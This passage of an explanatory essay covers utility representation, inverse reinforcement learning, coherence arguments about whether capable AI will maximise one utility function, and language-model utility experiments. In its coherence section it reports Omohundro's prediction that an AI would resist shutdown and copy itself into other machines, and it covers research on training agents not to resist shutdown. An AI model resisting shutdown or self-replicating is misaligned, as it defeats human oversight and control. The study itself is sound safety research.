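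That seems to conflict with Okasha's view that we need the summary reading to give advice. However, someone who accepts the summary reading can still advise the traveller to meet the four conditions. Meacham and Weisberg accept this but note that we then don't need the theorem, because the argument for expected utility started from the claim that she should meet those conditions.

They would rather treat utility as a theoretical notion that comes from everyday talk about desire, and leave it to psychologists to find out how it behaves. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* also avoids constructing utilities from preferences. It takes utilities as given and justifies a version of the expected-value rule by starting from dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that is better whatever happens. Someone who starts this way needs a separate reason to think that a particular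 agent has utilities.

### A different function with a different rule

Even an agent who meets all the conditions fits more than one description. Lyle Zynda argued this about degrees of belief in 2000. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of replacing each probability $p$ below 1 with $1/(1-p) - 2$, so that 0, 1/2 and 3/4 become −1, 0 and 2. The new numbers break the laws of probability, but they keep events in the same order of likelihood. We can therefore use them to describe the same agent if we also change the rule that connects beliefs with choices.

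The same thing works for utilities. Let $w(x) = e^{u(x)}$, where $e$ is about 2.718. For the traveller, $w$ gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 1.822 and Cardiff 2.718. Instead of multiplying each utility by its probability and adding, we raise each $w$ to the power of its probability and multiply:

$$w(x_1)^{p_1} \times \dots \times w(x_n)^{p_n} = e^{p_1u(x_1) + \dots + p_nu(x_n)} = e^{EU(L)}.$$

A higher expected utility always gives a higher product, so the two rules rank every lottery in the same way:

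| Lottery | Expected value of $u$ | Product using $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |
| coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff | 0.5 | 1.649 |
| Bangkok | 0.6 | 1.822 |
| 70% chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam | 0.7 | 2.014 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 2.718 |

But $u$ and $w$ imply different desires if we read the gaps between the numbers as strengths of preference. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is larger than the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on $u$ (0.6 against 0.4), but smaller on $w$ (0.822 against 0.896). We can make the difference as large as we like by changing the unit of $u$ before computing $w$ from it. If the cities have utilities of 0, 6 and 10, the values of $w$ are 1, about 403 and about 22,026, which puts Bangkok less than 2% of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

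The uniqueness part of the theorem doesn't exclude $w$, because the product rule doesn't take expectations. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, therefore distinguish two kinds of cardinal utility. A function is *absolutely* cardinal if only its positive affine transformations would represent the preferences equally well, whatever rule we use. It is *relatively* cardinal if this holds only for a given rule, as it does for the utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. So the traveller's preferences fix $u$, apart from its zero and unit, only if we assume that she takes expectations.

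Baccelli and Mongin think many economists missed this distinction after the war. Some believed that von Neumann and Morgenstern had revived the nineteenth-century idea of measurable satisfaction. Others dismissed the new utility as merely ordinal, which was also a mistake, because an ordinal scale allows many changes that the expectation rule does not.

### Are the two descriptions really rivals?

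Perhaps $u$ and $w$ are two ways of writing the same facts. Instead of comparing differences in $u$, we can compare *ratios* in $w$. Bangkok's $w$ is 1.822 times Amsterdam's, and Cardiff's is only 1.492 times Bangkok's, so on this comparison the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is again the larger one. Sound engineers have a similar choice between measuring intensity directly and using decibels, which turn ratios of intensity into differences.

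Zynda took a stronger view of this kind about belief, holding that only the features shared by every representation of an agent's preferences are real. On his view, an agent can think one thing more likely than another, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it.

Meacham and Weisberg reply that we need the magnitudes to explain how people behave. If you had to stake a prize either on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, you would hardly have to think. You would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. Presumably this is partly because your confidence in the two claims differs greatly in the first case and only slightly in the second. The traveller's hesitations could likewise be evidence of how strong her preferences are. This is a good reply to someone who thinks only the order is real, but it doesn't favour $u$ over $w$,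 because ratios close to 1 could explain her hesitation just as well as small differences could.

A realist thinks that the lotteries measure a quantity that exists independently of our choice of rule. The natural way to support this view is to measure the same quantity by another method. Baccelli and Mongin find a basis for this in the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who hoped to measure differences in utility through several kinds of choice. One kind is a choice between risk-free exchanges. For example, someone who owns a toaster and a waxer chooses whether to trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender.

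Suppose the traveller holds one ticket to Amsterdam and one to Bangkok, and we offer to upgrade either the Amsterdam ticket to Bangkok or the Bangkok ticket to Cardiff. If the value of two trips is the sum of their separate values, $u$ predicts that she upgrades the Amsterdam ticket, because two trips to Bangkok are worth 1.2 and trips to Amsterdam and Cardiff are worth 1. If we add values of $w$ instead, two trips to Bangkok are worth 3.644 and trips to Amsterdam and Cardiff are worth 3.718, so she should upgrade the Bangkok ticket. Her choice involves no gambles, so it is evidence for $u$ or $w$ that doesn't depend on the expectation rule.

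But it also depends on the assumption that a second trip to Bangkok is worth as much as the first. Baccelli and Mongin raise a similar problem for another of Suppes's methods, which uses the amount someone would pay for each exchange. We then have to assume that she ranks sums of money the same way whatever goods she has.

Suppes also used the frequency of choices. If people choose more reliably between options that are further apart in value, we can compare two gaps by comparing how often they pick the better option in each pair. On one common rule, the chance that the traveller picks $x$ over $y$ is $w(x)/(w(x) + w(y))$, which depends only on $u(x) - u(y)$. Under this rule, she picks Bangkok over Amsterdam about 65% of the time and Cardiff over Bangkok about 60% of the time. If her choices between lotteries, her choices between upgrades and the frequencies of her choices all imply that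 the first step is larger, it is much less plausible that this result is an artefact of one rule.

There was little early evidence for such agreement. In 1957, Donald Davidson, Suppes and Sidney Siegel tried to measure utilities with gambles on an event that people were equally willing to bet on or against. Their subjects had preferences between heads and tails, and between odd and even numbers, so the experimenters used a die marked with the nonsense syllables "ZEJ" and "ZOJ". They obtained some utility functions, but Suppes later recognised that the data were inconclusive. He never ran experiments on exchanges without risk, and in 1965 he and R. Duncan Luce knew of no one who had.

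Even if the methods agreed, that wouldn't show that the traveller's desires come as differences in $u$ rather than ratios in $w$. Someone who prefers $w$ can describe the upgrades by multiplying the values of the two trips in each pair, which gives 3.32 for two trips to Bangkok and 2.718 for the other pair. So the realist can reasonably hope to show that one quantity lies behind several kinds of choice, but the scale we use for it is still partly a convention.

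### Working backwards from behaviour

So far we have assumed that we know how the traveller ranks every lottery. Observers usually see only some of an agent's choices, so more rival descriptions fit what they see. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied *inverse reinforcement learning*, working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each situation, and the agent tries to get the largest total it can over time. Ng and Russell noticed that many reward functions fit the agent's behaviour, even if we assume it does this perfectly. One of them gives zero to every situation and, like any constant function, fits all behaviour.

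Suppose a cleaning robot always rolls to the far end of a corridor, where its charger is. Its reward might be for being at the charger, being at the far end, or staying away from the front door. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, with a preference for simple functions. This excludes reward functions that are zero everywhere, but it can't distinguish a robot that is after the charger from one that is after the far end unless we move the charger.

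Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is much worse if the agent may be irrational. We then have to infer both what the agent wants and its planner, their term for how it turns its wants into actions. Suppose a dieter eats a slice of cake. She may want to lose weight but have a weak will. She may want the cake and act on this perfectly. She may want above all to avoid cake, and have a planner that always does the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing, and have a planner that simply moves her hand to the cake.

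These possibilities exist for any behaviour. If the rule "take the option with the highest value" fits an agent with value function $R$, then "take the option with the lowest value" fits her equally well with $-R$. One might hope that the correct combination is simpler than the others, but switching both signs hardly makes a description longer. The combination of no wants and a fixed planner is even harder to exclude. Any correct account of the dieter's wants and weaknesses lets us work out her behaviour, so a bare description of the behaviour can't need to be much longer than that account, and it may be a lot shorter. We can turn the bare description into a combination by giving every outcome the value zero and letting the planner produce the behaviour directly. (The trivial function on histories, combined with a perfect planner, is about as short.)

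Requiring a short utility function helped with the strong chess player only because we assumed that she plays to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need assumptions that no amount of behaviour can supply. One might be that an action was a mistake if the person regrets it and takes steps to avoid repeating it. Meacham and Weisberg's discussion of temptation relies on a similar judgement. Both ordinary people and psychologists usually explain cases like the dieter's by impulses that interfere with what she wants, although we could say instead that her utilities changed for a moment.

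Behaviour can still reveal what an agent has learned about the world. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, we can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices. The better the agent performs, or the more complex its goals, the more accurate the model has to be. But in this proof we set the agent's goals and so already know them, which means the result doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of finding out what an agent wants.

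### Evidence for each reading

On the summary reading, the relevant evidence is the traveller's further preferences. If utilities measured with some lotteries correctly predict how she ranks all the others, she has this utility function, whatever we might discover about her brain.

On the causal reading, success with new lotteries is only indirect evidence. It makes a memorised list of answers unlikely, but many other mechanisms could produce it. For example, two machines could choose holidays exactly as she does, one by storing the numbers 0, 0.6 and 1 and taking expectations, and the other by storing 1, 1.822 and 2.718 and using the product rule. No choice between lotteries would distinguish them while they work properly.

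An engineer could distinguish the two machines by reducing the stored number for Bangkok by 0.1 in each. The one that takes expectations now has 0.5 for Bangkok, so it ranks Bangkok level with a 50% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The other now has 1.722, whose natural logarithm is about 0.54, so it ranks Bangkok level with a 54% chance. Just reading the numbers would not be enough, because a stored number may have no influence on what the machine picks.

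On the interpretive reading, both kinds of evidence count, along with anything else that helps to make sense of the agent. If the robot follows its charger from room to room, takes detours around closed doors and goes back when someone moves the charger again, it is hard to find a better account than that it wants to reach the charger, even if no engineer has found a stored number for it. Learning how the robot works could still overturn that account, for instance by revealing that someone in the next room has been steering it by radio. But when two accounts fit all the evidence equally well, as $u$ with expectations and $w$ with products might for the traveller, on this reading no further fact determines which one is hers.

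## Will capable artificial agents come to have one utility function?

Some writers on AI predict that a sufficiently capable machine will act as if it maximised a single utility function, whatever its builders intended. Their argument, known as the coherence argument, is that any other machine would sometimes act to its own disadvantage, and that a capable machine would not.

### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

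Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, brought the argument into debates about AI. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that systems able to improve themselves converge on a design from von Neumann's work in economics, and that they develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. Omohundro (2008) expected a chess-playing robot to resist shutdown and break into other machines to copy itself unless its designers took special care. He tried to derive the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the requirement that a system have no "vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses that make it lose resources without any benefit.

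Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about advanced AI, gave another version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose he prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for a pineapple one, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. He ends up with the slice he started with and one penny less. His strategy is *dominated*, meaning another available strategy is better in some respect he cares about and worse in none.

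Yudkowsky also gives an example without a cycle. Robert, a hospital administrator, wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs a million dollars and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs 100,000 dollars and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved 30. If he can't save more lives by moving money around, then some price per life separates what he bought from what he refused, apart from purchases too large for what was left of the budget. Robert needn't have any price in mind. If he accepts every option that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life and rejects every option above 600,000, with none in between, any price between those two figures fits his choices.

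This result relies on Robert's aim, which already ranks every possible outcome by the number of lives saved. Yudkowsky also considers a Robert who values old and young people differently. Then either some exchange rate between them fits his choices, or he could have saved more people of one age without saving fewer of the other. But Robert may have no view about how many seventy-year-olds are worth one ten-year-old. He can pick any plan that wastes no money, and a rate may fit that plan even though he had no rate in mind when he chose it.

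In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley set out the general argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. There are theorems proving that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

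Thornley objected that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four conditions on preferences with a utility function, and it involves no trades or losses. Savage's theorem and the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem don't involve any either. Dutch book arguments construct bets that guarantee a loss for anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences.

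The closest candidate is the complete class theorem, which concerns policies for acting on observations. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that are all above zero. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley found the same gap in Omohundro's derivation, which ignores completeness and so at most rules out cyclic preferences. The forum post *AI prediction case study 5* also identifies Omohundro's step from having goals to having a utility function as a key assumption.

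### What a money pump adds

We need money-pump arguments to connect the four conditions with losses, and these arguments depend on assumptions about how the agent makes a series of choices. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) requires that the agent know all the offers in advance, because an agent can lose money to somebody better informed without having bad preferences.

The simple money pump against cyclic preferences fails this test. The traveller prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff and Cardiff to Amsterdam. She holds a ticket to Amsterdam and knows that she can swap it for Cardiff, then swap Cardiff for Bangkok, then pay a dollar to swap Bangkok for Amsterdam. She can predict that she would make the last swap, so taking Bangkok means ending up in Amsterdam a dollar poorer. She therefore keeps the Cardiff ticket and pays nothing.

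Gustafsson repairs the pump by asking for the money first. The traveller again holds a ticket to Amsterdam, and she knows that she will get up to three offers:

- She can pay a dollar to keep Amsterdam and end the deal.
- If she refuses, she can swap Amsterdam for Bangkok and end the deal.
- If she refuses again, she can swap Amsterdam for Cardiff.

At the last offer she would take Cardiff, so at the second offer she is in effect choosing between Bangkok and Cardiff, and would take Bangkok. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between Bangkok and Amsterdam minus a dollar. If she prefers Amsterdam by more than a dollar, she pays, although she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer.

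This reasoning assumes that her choice at each point depends only on the options still ahead of her, a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. She could escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer, but she would then have to keep Amsterdam at the last offer even though she prefers Cardiff.

Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. He wants to establish what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about machines.

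### A pump against incomplete preferences

Thornley uses the example of an agent that can't rank a Fabergé egg (A) against a long-lost wedding album (B). The agent prefers the egg with an extra dollar (A+) to A, but can't rank A+ against B either. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer A+ to B.

The agent starts with A+. A trader offers it B, and since it doesn't prefer A+ to B, it may accept. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has A, the egg without the dollar, which it ranks below A+. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this kind in 1997.

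The agent's preferences don't require it to make either trade, whereas the cyclic traveller prefers every step that leads to her loss. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Having given up A+, it refuses A and keeps B, the album. It doesn't rank the album below A+, so it has not chosen a dominated strategy.

The policy won't make an agent that looks ahead act against its preferences. Suppose the agent gives up X and later has to choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must take Z. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then Z is also worse than X, by transitivity, so giving up X could only have led to something worse, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it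 knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

The agent's preferences remain incomplete. If it finds the album in the attic and someone offers it the egg in exchange, it may accept or refuse, and an extra dollar needn't make a difference. So a single utility function can't represent its preferences.

The policy violates separability. Two agents can hold the same album and receive the same offer, yet one must refuse because it gave up A+ earlier, while the other may accept. Someone who thinks the past should never matter can therefore still object to the policy. But this objection is a weak reason to predict that machines won't follow it. A machine can easily remember what it has turned down, and under the policy it uses that memory only to decide between options it doesn't rank.

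### Are there really no coherence theorems?

Rohin Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for switching from any state of the world to any other, and would never pay a positive total for a series of switches that returns it to where it began. Then if it would pay to switch from state A to state B and from B to C, it must demand payment to switch from C back to A. Otherwise, the three switches would form a money pump.

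Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it excludes only cycles and doesn't establish that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah had already noted that the theorem assumes completeness by giving every switch a price. He thought it unreasonable to expect an informal summary of a theorem to list every such assumption.

Other commenters objected to Thornley's definition. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses the term more broadly, for theorems on which an agent suffers some penalty unless its beliefs or behaviour are consistent in some way. Shah's theorem meets this definition. One defender of Yudkowsky's essay added that it never mentions the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and that the more relevant theorems derive an agent's probabilities instead of taking them as given.

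These are fair objections to the claim that there are no coherence theorems. But they don't support the prediction that capable machines will maximise expected utility, because none of the theorems shows that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid losses. Shah agreed that completeness was doubtful, though he said he had already made the same point by asking why an AI should have preferences about the world at all.

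### The pizza contract

In 2019 the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that markets are a counterexample to the coherence argument, because a market made up of utility maximisers can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. He suggested thinking of such systems as committees of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, later persuaded him that he was wrong, and in 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such committees will tend to complete their preferences.

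In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least. Among the other toppings, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they don't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

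To see what the vetoes cost, suppose John's utilities for pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy are 2, 1 and 0, and David's are 1, 0 and 2. A coin toss decides what happens. On heads they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. On tails they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. They have four possible plans:

| Plan | Possible pizzas, equally likely | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
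|---|---|---|---|
| never swap | mushroom or anchovy | 0.5 | 1 |
| swap only on heads | anchovy either way | 0 | 2 |
| swap only on tails | mushroom or pepperoni | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| always swap | anchovy or pepperoni | 1 | 1.5 |

If both use their vetoes, they never swap. If they agree by contract, before the toss, to give up their vetoes, they always swap, and each gains 0.5. The chance of anchovy stays the same, and a half chance of mushroom becomes a half chance of pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. The contract also completes their ranking of the three pizzas, with pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom.

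If heads has a probability of only 0.2, this contract lowers David's expected utility from 1.6 to 1.2, because he gives up anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract, so that John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/4. The chance of anchovy then stays at 0.8, the 0.2 chance of mushroom becomes a 0.2 chance of pepperoni, and John and David each gain 0.2 in expected utility.

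Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a gain is available whenever a system prefers one state to another and does not rank some third state against either. The example of the egg and the album also has this structure. They conclude that systems have an incentive to keep making commitments until no such gaps remain. For markets, this would mean that anyone who finds a gap could make money by arranging the contract that closes it.

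The claim has limits, some of which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. The subagents need similar beliefs about which trades are coming, and those trades must actually come. One commenter imagines two castaways and a rescue boat with room for only one. Neither will agree to the other's rescue, because the one left behind can't get anything in return. The proof also yields only a ranking of states, not a utility function whose expectation ranks lotteries.

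### Does the gain come from completing preferences?

Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, which considers each trade in isolation. He proposed another rule, Caprice, under which an agent should reject a series of trades if another available series leads to something at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to one. It may choose freely among the rest. An agent that has mushroom and knows it can swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni won't stay with mushroom, although it still doesn't rank anchovy against either.

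Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which trades they will get. Suppose the agent has only a 10% chance of being offered pepperoni after swapping to anchovy. Thornley answered that the agent can compare lotteries. With the utilities above, giving up mushroom would reduce John's expected utility from 1 to 0.2 and raise David's from 0 to 1.9. Keeping mushroom is therefore worse on David's function but not on John's, so Caprice permits it.

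A commenter thought that keeping mushroom was still a mistake. If the offer of pepperoni would have come, the agent has missed something it prefers, and if not, it has only missed anchovy, which it doesn't rank against mushroom. But a rule against all such choices leads to a cycle. Consider the egg and the album again:

- The album beats a coin toss that gives the album minus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails, because the album is better on heads and unranked on tails.
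- That toss beats the egg, because it is unranked on heads and better on tails.
- The egg beats a toss that gives the egg minus a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails.
- That toss beats the album.

An agent that followed the rule would therefore have the kind of preferences that Gustafsson's pump exploits.

Thornley also doubted that an agent would feel any pressure to change. If the agent sees the better series of trades, Caprice allows it to take them; otherwise, it won't know that it has lost anything. The pressure must come from something with more foresight than the agent, such as a designer or a training process that selects agents by their results. Wentworth and Lorell also had this case in mind, and their argument is strongest here. But a designer who wants an agent with incomplete preferences can also train it to plan ahead.

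The pizza example supports Thornley on one point. John and David would gain just as much by adopting the plan "always swap" for this coin toss, without agreeing on any ranking for other occasions.

However, following a plan can look much like having one utility function. If we add John's and David's utilities, "always swap" has the highest total, 2.5. "Swap only on heads" has the highest total if David's utilities count three times as much as John's, and "swap only on tails" does if John's count three times as much as David's. In general, if an agent has finitely many plans and can randomise among them, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of its utility functions. An observer who watched the agent carry out one such plan could therefore represent the agent with a single function. But two copies of the agent with the same preferences could pick different plans, in which case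 the observer would assign them different utility functions.

Wentworth and Lorell have a good argument that capable agents won't keep vetoing trades one at a time, but Thornley argues, also persuasively, that such agents can avoid the losses this causes without completing their preferences.

### Independence and sticking to a plan

Suppose a machine prefers 3,000 pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. These preferences violate independence, as people's choices seemed to in Kahneman and Tversky's two problems.

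The machine holds a ticket for a two-stage lottery. It has a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, which gives an 80% chance of 4,000 pounds, so the ticket gives a 20% chance of 4,000 pounds. The machine knows that if it reaches the second stage, a trader will offer it 3,000 pounds for certain instead. It predicts that it would accept, which would leave it with a 25% chance of 3,000 pounds. It prefers the 20% chance of 4,000, so it pays a pound now to cancel the trader's offer. But it could have kept both the ticket and the pound by refusing the offer if it came.

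The machine can avoid this loss by making a plan at the start and keeping to it. But at the second stage it has to refuse a guaranteed 3,000 pounds that it would prefer if it faced the choice afresh. Thornley's agent with the album never has to refuse an option it prefers, because it uses its policy only to choose between options that it doesn't rank.

Gustafsson argues against relying on an agent's resolve to stick to a plan. Whether machines will have this resolve is partly an engineering question, since a designer could build one that ranks whole plans and then carries out the best. Such a machine could violate independence without ever paying to cancel an offer. The money pump therefore works only against agents that violate independence and also reconsider at every step.

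### How much does exploitability matter?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that the prediction doesn't follow even if the money pumps work. He suspects the pump for completeness succeeds if we only want to model an AI's behaviour, but he thinks the case for continuity fails. The traveller who refuses any risk of Amsterdam would pay the same dollar to remove a one-in-a-billion risk as to remove a 10% risk. That is strange, but she gets something she values each time, so she doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss.

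Bales mainly questions whether developers would bother to remove every vulnerability. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the right goods. Swindlers usually rely on lies, threats or superior knowledge, and these work against expected-utility maximisers too. The effort of making an AI's preferences consistent could instead go into teaching it about financial markets, which might protect its money better. Any agent with a detailed picture of the world would also need too much computation to maximise expected utility exactly, though it could do so approximately.

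Organisations under heavy competition often tolerate inconsistency. A company board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent, like the traveller who preferred whichever city was better on two of three criteria. Many companies use majority votes anyway, presumably because the danger is small or the benefits outweigh it.

An AI might also have reasons to keep its inconsistencies. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. It could remove the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C, but the successor would then pay to exchange C for A, which the original would regard as paying for something worse. If the original cares about what its successor brings about, this gives it a reason to leave the cycle in place. Minds with cyclic preferences could therefore be more stable than one would expect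 from the money-pump argument.

Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the expected-utility conditions than humans do. Humans may do worse because they notice more distinctions and so have more preferences that could conflict. Bales presents this as only suggestive, and an engineered system might not follow the same pattern.

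Bales defends the weaker claim that the threat of exploitation will make AI systems more like expected-utility maximisers than they would otherwise be, especially in common situations and where others are likely to take advantage of them. Grace also argues that there is a force towards goal-directed behaviour. We can't infer from either claim how closely machines will approach a single utility function. Even if they reached one, we would need to know something about its content to predict what they would do, since any behaviour fits some utility function on histories.

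### Building agents without one utility function

Some researchers would rather not build expected-utility maximisers even if they could. In 2019 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have a single objective function. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain sets of ethical conditions that each seem compelling, so a machine with a complete ranking must violate at least one condition in each set. Eckersley suggested giving machines partial rankings, or probabilities for several complete rankings, to represent the uncertainty in these cases.

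In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticised the assumption that an AI should maximise the satisfaction of human preferences. They deny that rationality requires maximising expected utility, and argue that human preferences often fail to capture what people value. They propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. Such an assistant could act sensibly within its role without ranking every possible state of the world.

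Thornley proposes a more specific use for incomplete preferences, which is to make agents less inclined to resist shutdown. A machine that pursues a goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. For example, an agent could prefer collecting three coins to collecting two before a shutdown at noon, but have no preference between being shut down at noon and at one o'clock.

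Indifference would not be enough to remove the agent's reason to delay its shutdown. Suppose the agent were indifferent between two coins with a shutdown at noon and three coins with a shutdown at one o'clock. If it could get a fourth coin in the extra hour, the agent would prefer the later shutdown and might pay to delay it. If it instead has a preferential gap, so that no number of extra coins makes it prefer the later shutdown, it has no such reason to delay.

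Thornley and colleagues tested a training method for this in 2024, using simple agents in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. They received less reward for repeating a run length, so the best strategy was to vary the length and collect as many coins as possible within each, which they learned to do. This is early evidence that the training works, but these agents were far simpler than the agents that might actually resist shutdown. Random choices also don't prove that an agent has a gap in its preferences, since an indifferent agent might choose at random too.

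Thornley also acknowledges that agents usually have a reason to keep their preferences that doesn't apply to their gaps. An agent expects that losing a preference would make it act worse by its current standards. But if someone offered to replace a gap with a preference for later shutdowns, the choices the agent would then make between different lengths would not look worse to it now. Thornley has considered training agents to value keeping their present pattern of preferences, but he would not want to rely on that.

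## What do tests on language models show?

Researchers have fitted utility functions to the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) concluded from their fits that these models have value systems, which become more coherent as the models grow. Later experiments support part of this conclusion. A single ranking predicts most of a model's answers to one kind of question, but the sizes of the utilities depend heavily on the setting in which the question is asked.

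### A utility fitted to noisy answers

Mazeika and colleagues described 500 outcomes in short sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the outcomes two at a time to 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they put each question ten times in each order, because a model often gives different answers to the same question. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some, concentrating on pairs whose utilities looked close.

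A model isn't irrational just because its answers vary. But *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that when they do, we need a standard for what share of the answers must favour an option before we say the model prefers it.

A *random-utility model* supplies such a standard. It supposes that each option gets a fresh utility, drawn at random, every time the question comes up, and that the option with the higher draw wins. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which uses the same method, traces it to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927. In Mazeika and colleagues' version, the draws for an outcome $x$ follow a bell curve with mean $m_x$ and spread (standard deviation) $s_x$. To find how often the model should pick $x$ over $y$, we first divide the gap between their means by their combined spread:

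$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}.$$

The probability is then $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose a model's utility for Cardiff has mean 2 and spread 0.6, and its utility for Bangkok has mean 1 and spread 0.8. The denominator is $\sqrt{0.36+0.64} = 1$, so the model should pick Cardiff with probability $\Phi(1)$, or about 84% of the time. If both spreads were twice as large and the means stayed the same, the probability would fall to $\Phi(0.5)$, or about 69%.

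The "utility" that such studies report is the mean. It is a well-defined function on outcomes once we fix a zero and a unit, but it summarises many noisy choices and can't be inferred from any one of them. The method also needs this noise to measure how far apart the outcomes are. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries to measure the difference in utility between Bangkok and Cardiff, whereas this method uses how reliably the model picks Cardiff over Bangkok. If a model never varied its answers, we could learn only how it ranks the outcomes.

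### Which parts of coherence did they measure?

Mazeika and colleagues checked for cycles by drawing three outcomes at random and sampling the model's preferences among them. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of these triples formed a cycle. Random answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

They also fitted utilities to some of the answers and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the remaining choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

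This is good evidence for a stable ranking within one format. It is weak evidence about the distances between outcomes, because a prediction counts as correct if the model usually picks the option with the higher mean, whether it does so 55% or 99% of the time.

The lottery test provides better evidence about the distances between utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each lottery, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, as they did for any other option. They then compared it with the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes. The average gap shrank as the models grew, even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for instance when comparing "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with victories by particular candidates. This is the most interesting result in the paper, because the fitting procedure doesn't force utilities estimated from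 the noise in a model's choices to follow the averaging rule for lotteries. But the test checks the theorem's conclusion only on average over the chosen lotteries, and a small average gap could hide systematic violations of independence in particular cases such as Allais's.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear formulas, called probes, to predict the utilities from the activity inside a model. The probes were more accurate on larger models. This suggests that the larger models contain information about the ranking, though a probe can't show whether that information causes the choices.

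Evidence that the utilities guide other behaviour is weaker. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between utility and behaviour. A ranking can therefore predict very well which option a model says it prefers without predicting how hard the model works for what it ranks highest.

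### Testing the four conditions

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions separately. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

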